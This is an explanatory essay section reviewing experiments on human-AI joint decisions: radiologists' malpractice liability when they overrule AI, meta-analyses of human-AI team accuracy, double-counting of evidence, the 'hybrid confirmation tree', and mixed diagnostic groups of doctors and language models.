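The prospect of being blamed for an error can also change how people use AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which members of the US public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether the jurors learned how often it was wrong. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives the number of participants as 1,334 and reports some of the results more exactly. The table combines the results from both accounts for the brain bleed case.

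| What jurors read about the AI | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI used | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that half its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was almost 23 percentage points higher when the AI had caught the bleed and the radiologist had missed it than when both had missed it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had caught the cancer, compared with 63.5% when both had missed it.

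This penalty is partly reasonable, because a correct alarm is evidence that the bleed was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But when jurors learned that half the alarms were false, the penalty disappeared, which suggests many had assumed the AI was rarely wrong. Bernstein thinks people often treat AI as "magic".

The participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. The experiment also covered only missed diagnoses, so it did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a harmful procedure.

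A follow-up suggests that the order of work matters too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who, in both versions of the case, wrongly rejected the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort or the independent first look, but the study cannot separate the two.

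### Liability for rejecting advice in Germany

Research on how American jurors judge a doctor's use of AI may also be relevant to European law, because German doctors reacted similarly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They also included 248 German doctors, because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts.

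In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer comes to harm after a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues found that participants judged rejecting advice to give the standard dose less reasonable than accepting it. But a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from standard care. Grouping the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of rejecting advice from the effect of departing from standard care.

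| Who judged | Dose given | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, respondents rated the same treatment as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Chance could easily explain the differences for German doctors judging the standard dose and the German public judging the non-standard one. The other differences are harder to attribute to chance, but most are less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and people who rate a treatment as reasonable might not reach the same conclusion when giving a verdict.

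Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the same results mean that a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong gets some protection by agreeing with it and takes some risk by overriding it. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

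Suppose the AI flags 100 scans for a brain bleed and half the alarms are false. A radiologist who is not worried about lawsuits dismisses 40 of the 50 false alarms and, by mistake, two of the real bleeds. A worried radiologist dismisses only 15 false alarms and one real bleed. The worried radiologist therefore misses one fewer bleed but sends 25 more patients for needless follow-up. Many people would accept that trade for a brain bleed, but they might not if the follow-up were an operation, or if the AI recommended a dangerous drug.

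Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject the machine's output, but it does not protect them from a malpractice claim if they are wrong to do so. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who also worked on the follow-up study, told AJMC (2026) that he suspects software makers will be better able to shield themselves from liability. If he is right, doctors and hospitals will bear more of the liability when an override goes wrong, which is close to what Elish feared. Hospitals can reduce that risk by recording the doctor's own reading before she sees the AI's, and by keeping reliable figures on how often its alarms are false. A court could then judge the override by what she knew when she made it.

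## What experiments across many tasks show about deciding together

Lawmakers who require human oversight assume that a person can improve on a machine's decisions, or at least catch some of its mistakes. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County often did so, while most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did not. Both results depend on the particular people, software and rules involved. Controlled experiments across many tasks show more generally how often deciding together works and why it fails.

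### Better than the person alone, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the best-known synthesis of these experiments in 2024. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which gave 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people without it. But on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That would be 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

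Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy in tasks that required a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that required people to create something, such as a piece of text. A likely reason is that a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, whereas someone facing a yes/no question can only accept or reject the machine's answer. When people outperformed the AI on their own, adding AI improved their results, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own.

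Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a self-updating successor meta-analysis, in which AI agents find new experiments, decide which ones qualify, extract the results and pool them, with minimal human involvement. As of October 2026, with newer studies included, people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so the result does not show that the gap has grown.

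Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments understate how well people can do. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. In a typical study, people came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without ever finding out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on outcomes.

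With feedback, people working with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. Without it, they did 0.17 worse, though neither difference was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. However, the 0.30 gain is based on only 24 comparisons and could be zero. No study in the set randomly varied feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

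Feedback is also hard to get in decisions such as bail and breast screening, and people do not always learn the right lesson from it. Physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues kept trusting false labels even though they saw every patient's outcome.

### What a gain requires

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out mathematically when a human and a machine decide better together than either does alone. The answer depends on whether each corrects the other's errors.

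In the earlier example, a person is right in 80 of 100 cases and a machine in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on the right answer in 72 cases and disagree in 26, with the machine right in 18 of those and the person in eight. If the person always keeps an answer they share, the result depends only on how she handles the disagreements. Following the machine in all of them gives 90 correct answers, the same as the machine alone. To reach 93, she could accept the machine's answer in 17 of the 18 cases where it is right and reject it in four of the eight where it is wrong. She can therefore miss half of the machine's errors that she is able to catch and still improve on its results, provided she hardly ever rejects good advice.

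In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians corrected the machine less when it was much stronger than they were, which could remove the gain from combining the two. They call this a "dominance trap". A gain was still possible with some automation bias, as long as the clinicians and the machine tended to make mistakes on different cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

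People fall short of this standard partly because they cannot tell right advice from wrong well enough and misjudge how much the advice adds to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found both problems in an experiment with professional radiologists.

Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Moehring about a study in which more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with the help of an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million images. The tool alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most would have done better by copying it. Their assessments moved towards its predictions, but on average their accuracy did not change. Confident predictions made them more accurate, especially predictions that nothing was wrong, while uncertain ones made them less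 accurate than they were without advice.

This happened partly because they gave the predictions too little weight, and partly because they treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Counting the same evidence twice can change a treatment decision. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a certain shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by six. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 6 to 9, a 40% chance. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so it also reports 40%. Since she has learned nothing new, her estimate should stay at 40%. If she treats the AI's report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, an 80% chance. A doctor who treats patients only when pneumonia is more likely than not would treat this patient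 at 80% but not at 40%.

Double-counting evidence probably does the most harm when the AI is unsure, because those cases are close and a small error in weighing the evidence can change the decision. When the AI is confident and correct, even people who weigh the evidence poorly usually make the right decision.

The mix of mistakes varies between tasks. In a related experiment that Moehring described to Krass, fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, gave about the right weight to their own reading but too little to the AI's.

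Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn double-counting into a general model of when advice helps. They start with what the advice would be worth to someone who used it perfectly:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Here v(H) is the most that the person's own information can reduce the expected loss, and v(A, H) is the most that her information and the AI's together can reduce it. The model then subtracts a penalty for using the advice badly. Suppose a doctor would make 30 errors per 100 patients with no information, 20 with perfect use of her own information, and 17 with perfect use of both hers and the AI's. The advice can therefore prevent up to three errors. If double-counting adds four, she makes 21 errors and would have done better without the AI.

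The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When it is high, whichever of the two is more accurate should decide alone. At all three levels, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

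That last result comes from a model in which people always double-count, so it describes the risk without better training or tools. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should assign each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to both.

Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using. Other researchers are developing software that withholds advice that is unlikely to help. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that better-chosen advice helps only if people remain willing to take it.

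### What wrong advice does to people

Averages can hide serious harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which the engineers Morey, Rayo and Woods looked at good and bad predictions separately. They gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses the records of ten intensive-care patients and asked how concerned they were about each patient. Participants sometimes worked without AI and sometimes saw its estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

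*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the study measured how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. If nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap is 4 points. A 120% fall would make the gap −0.8, so the nurses would be more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

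Badly misleading predictions worsened participants' performance nearly twice as much as very good ones improved it. Notes on the patient's data hardly helped, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Some of the worst failures came on routine cases that participants handled easily without AI. These figures describe the extremes, so a hospital would need to know how often its own software is that wrong before deciding whether to switch it off.

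In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a loss that an overall score would have hidden. They had 416 people recruited online make 35,613 judgements about material such as factual answers, possible lies by AI models and plans for actions that might be unsafe. They took the most common answer among three raters as a committee's decision. In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each.

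| | Committees without AI | Committees with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

With Sonnet's help, the committees did 7.3 points better on questions Sonnet got right but worse on those it got wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Sonnet was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions. Committees without help got roughly 127 of those right, and committees with help only 71. In a different form of assistance, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but cut accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

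Listing alternative answers did not protect the raters from Sonnet's mistakes. On one test of whether models were lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so perhaps its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing. Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They also judged whether Sonnet was correct from its separate answers to the same questions, rather than from the advice each rater saw. The assistance may therefore not have caused the whole drop.

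### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can often delay a decision. A doctor can order another test, and a call screener can ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

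In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
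| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Besides guessing more often, participants with AI were less accurate and more confident. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, they were right 10% of the time and their average confidence rating was 75.9, compared with 28% and 29.6 for participants without AI. Putting money at stake made participants ask for advice less often, and accuracy with AI rose to 17%. In the last two experiments, it also made participants with AI decline to answer about six percentage points more often, but they still declined far less often than those without AI.

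We can't conclude from this that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. Relying on a tool that is usually right can be sensible, and ten cents gives people little reason to be careful. But the loss of caution is worrying for high-stakes decisions. A doctor who would have sent a puzzling patient to a specialist may instead act on a plausible answer, and nobody will record that she nearly made the referral.

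### Keeping the two judgements apart

One way to prevent the machine's answer from influencing a person is to hide it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and a machine judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. At least one person has therefore approved every outcome.

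If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and all their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the tree is

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and the third covers those where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 80% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928. The first person and the machine disagree in 26% of cases, so the tree uses 1.26 people per case on average. A majority vote among three such people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, would be right 89.6% of the time and use 2.32 people on average.

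The tree is more accurate than this machine because their answers differ only when both people disagree with the machine. Per 100 cases, both people disagree with it correctly 6.4 times and wrongly 3.6 times, a net gain of 2.8 correct decisions.

Shared errors can eliminate that gain. For example, the same blurred images might mislead both the people and the machine, so that each person is wrong in six of the ten cases the machine gets wrong, instead of two. To remain 80% accurate overall, each person must then be wrong in 14 of the other 90 cases. If the two people's mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they correctly overrule the machine in only 1.6 of 100 cases and wrongly overrule it in about 2.2. The tree's accuracy falls to 89.4%, slightly below the machine's 90%.

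Real data look more like this second example. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with recorded judgements from six datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was more accurate than the three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets.

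*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning several parties' probability forecasts into a decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. An institution therefore needs to know something about how the parties' mistakes overlap before it can rely on a rule such as the tree.

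The tree does let an institution choose whether to reduce false positives or false negatives. It can reduce false negatives by setting the machine to flag almost everything, so that one person's suspicion is enough to flag a case. Setting the machine to flag almost nothing reduces false positives, because both people must then agree before anyone acts.

### The tree against ordinary advice

Most institutions currently use AI as an adviser, so comparing the tree with AI advice is more practical. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists and colonoscopy doctors. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

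The tree's advantage came from how it resolved disagreements between the person and the AI. People who had already formed a view mostly kept it when the AI disagreed. They adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. In 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person about 21 times and wrongly disagreed about 13 times. At those rates, people who saw the AI's advice would get about 17 or 18 of these disagreements right, and the tree would get about 21 right.

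The tree was more accurate overall, but when the AI was wrong, the tree's final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than that of a person with AI advice. An institution especially worried about the AI's mistakes, perhaps because they fall mainly on one group of people, may reasonably prefer to use the AI as an adviser despite the lower average accuracy.

People given AI advice with an explanation were still usually less accurate than the tree, which did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equally well in two. The tree did worse in the other three, which all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time on that task, so the second person was little better than chance.

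The researchers simulated the trees by combining answers that people had given alone. A real tiebreaker would usually know that there was a disagreement, and might try harder or guess the AI's answer. The tree also uses more labour than the method it is compared with, though this matters less in breast screening, where two people already read each scan. One arm of the English EDITH trial comes close to a confirmation tree, because AI replaces the second reader and human experts settle disagreements about recall.

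### Mixed groups making diagnoses

The tree handles yes/no questions, but a doctor often has to choose from hundreds of possible diseases. In that case, a hospital can have people and models diagnose separately, then combine their diagnoses.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test of this idea by Zöller and colleagues. They compared the answers of medical professionals with those of five language models on more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses, over 40,000 answers in all. They then simulated groups of people, models or both. Groups of models outperformed 85% of individual human diagnosticians. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, made the group more accurate, and groups with several of each did best.

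This is because people and models made different kinds of errors. When the models failed, a person often knew the answer. Two wrong answers are also less likely to match on an open question than on a yes/no question, so agreement on an open question is stronger evidence that both answers are right.

This is some of the best evidence for complementarity, but it comes from written cases with the relevant facts already collected, and Zöller and colleagues did not test treatment or recovery. Asking several doctors about every patient would be expensive, so the more practical finding for a hospital is that a single model can improve a group of doctors who would discuss the case anyway.

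### What stronger models change

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they also leave people less to add. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on newer models, the models were often right on all but the hardest question.

The confirmation tree makes this easy to calculate. It beats the machine alone only if

(h/(1 − h))² > m/(1 − m),

that is, if the square of a person's odds of being right is greater than the machine's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1 when squared, so they can improve on a machine that is right up to 94% of the time. If the machine is right 98% of the time, its odds are 49 to 1, and each person would need to be right more than 87.5% of the time. With 80% people, the tree would make 4.6 errors per 100 cases where the machine alone makes two. All of this assumes unrelated mistakes, so the real requirement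 is usually higher.

Adding a person to a model may still help more than adding a second model. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other. If someone could always pick the right answer when either partner had it, pairing people with a model would give about 78% to 79% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 75% for the two models together. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that are hard for models, so the potential gain is probably smaller in ordinary work.

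Nobody yet knows how to choose that well between the person's answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing on 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better partner. A hospital gains little from people's ability to correct a model's errors if it can't tell which cases need correcting.

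People have a more dependable advantage when, like the Allegheny screeners, they know something the AI doesn't. In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that information about the patient's context made radiologists more accurate, while the AI's predictions did not. But if a hospital later gives the AI the same information, its radiologists may start counting the patient's history twice, along with the image, once in their own judgment and again through the AI's prediction.
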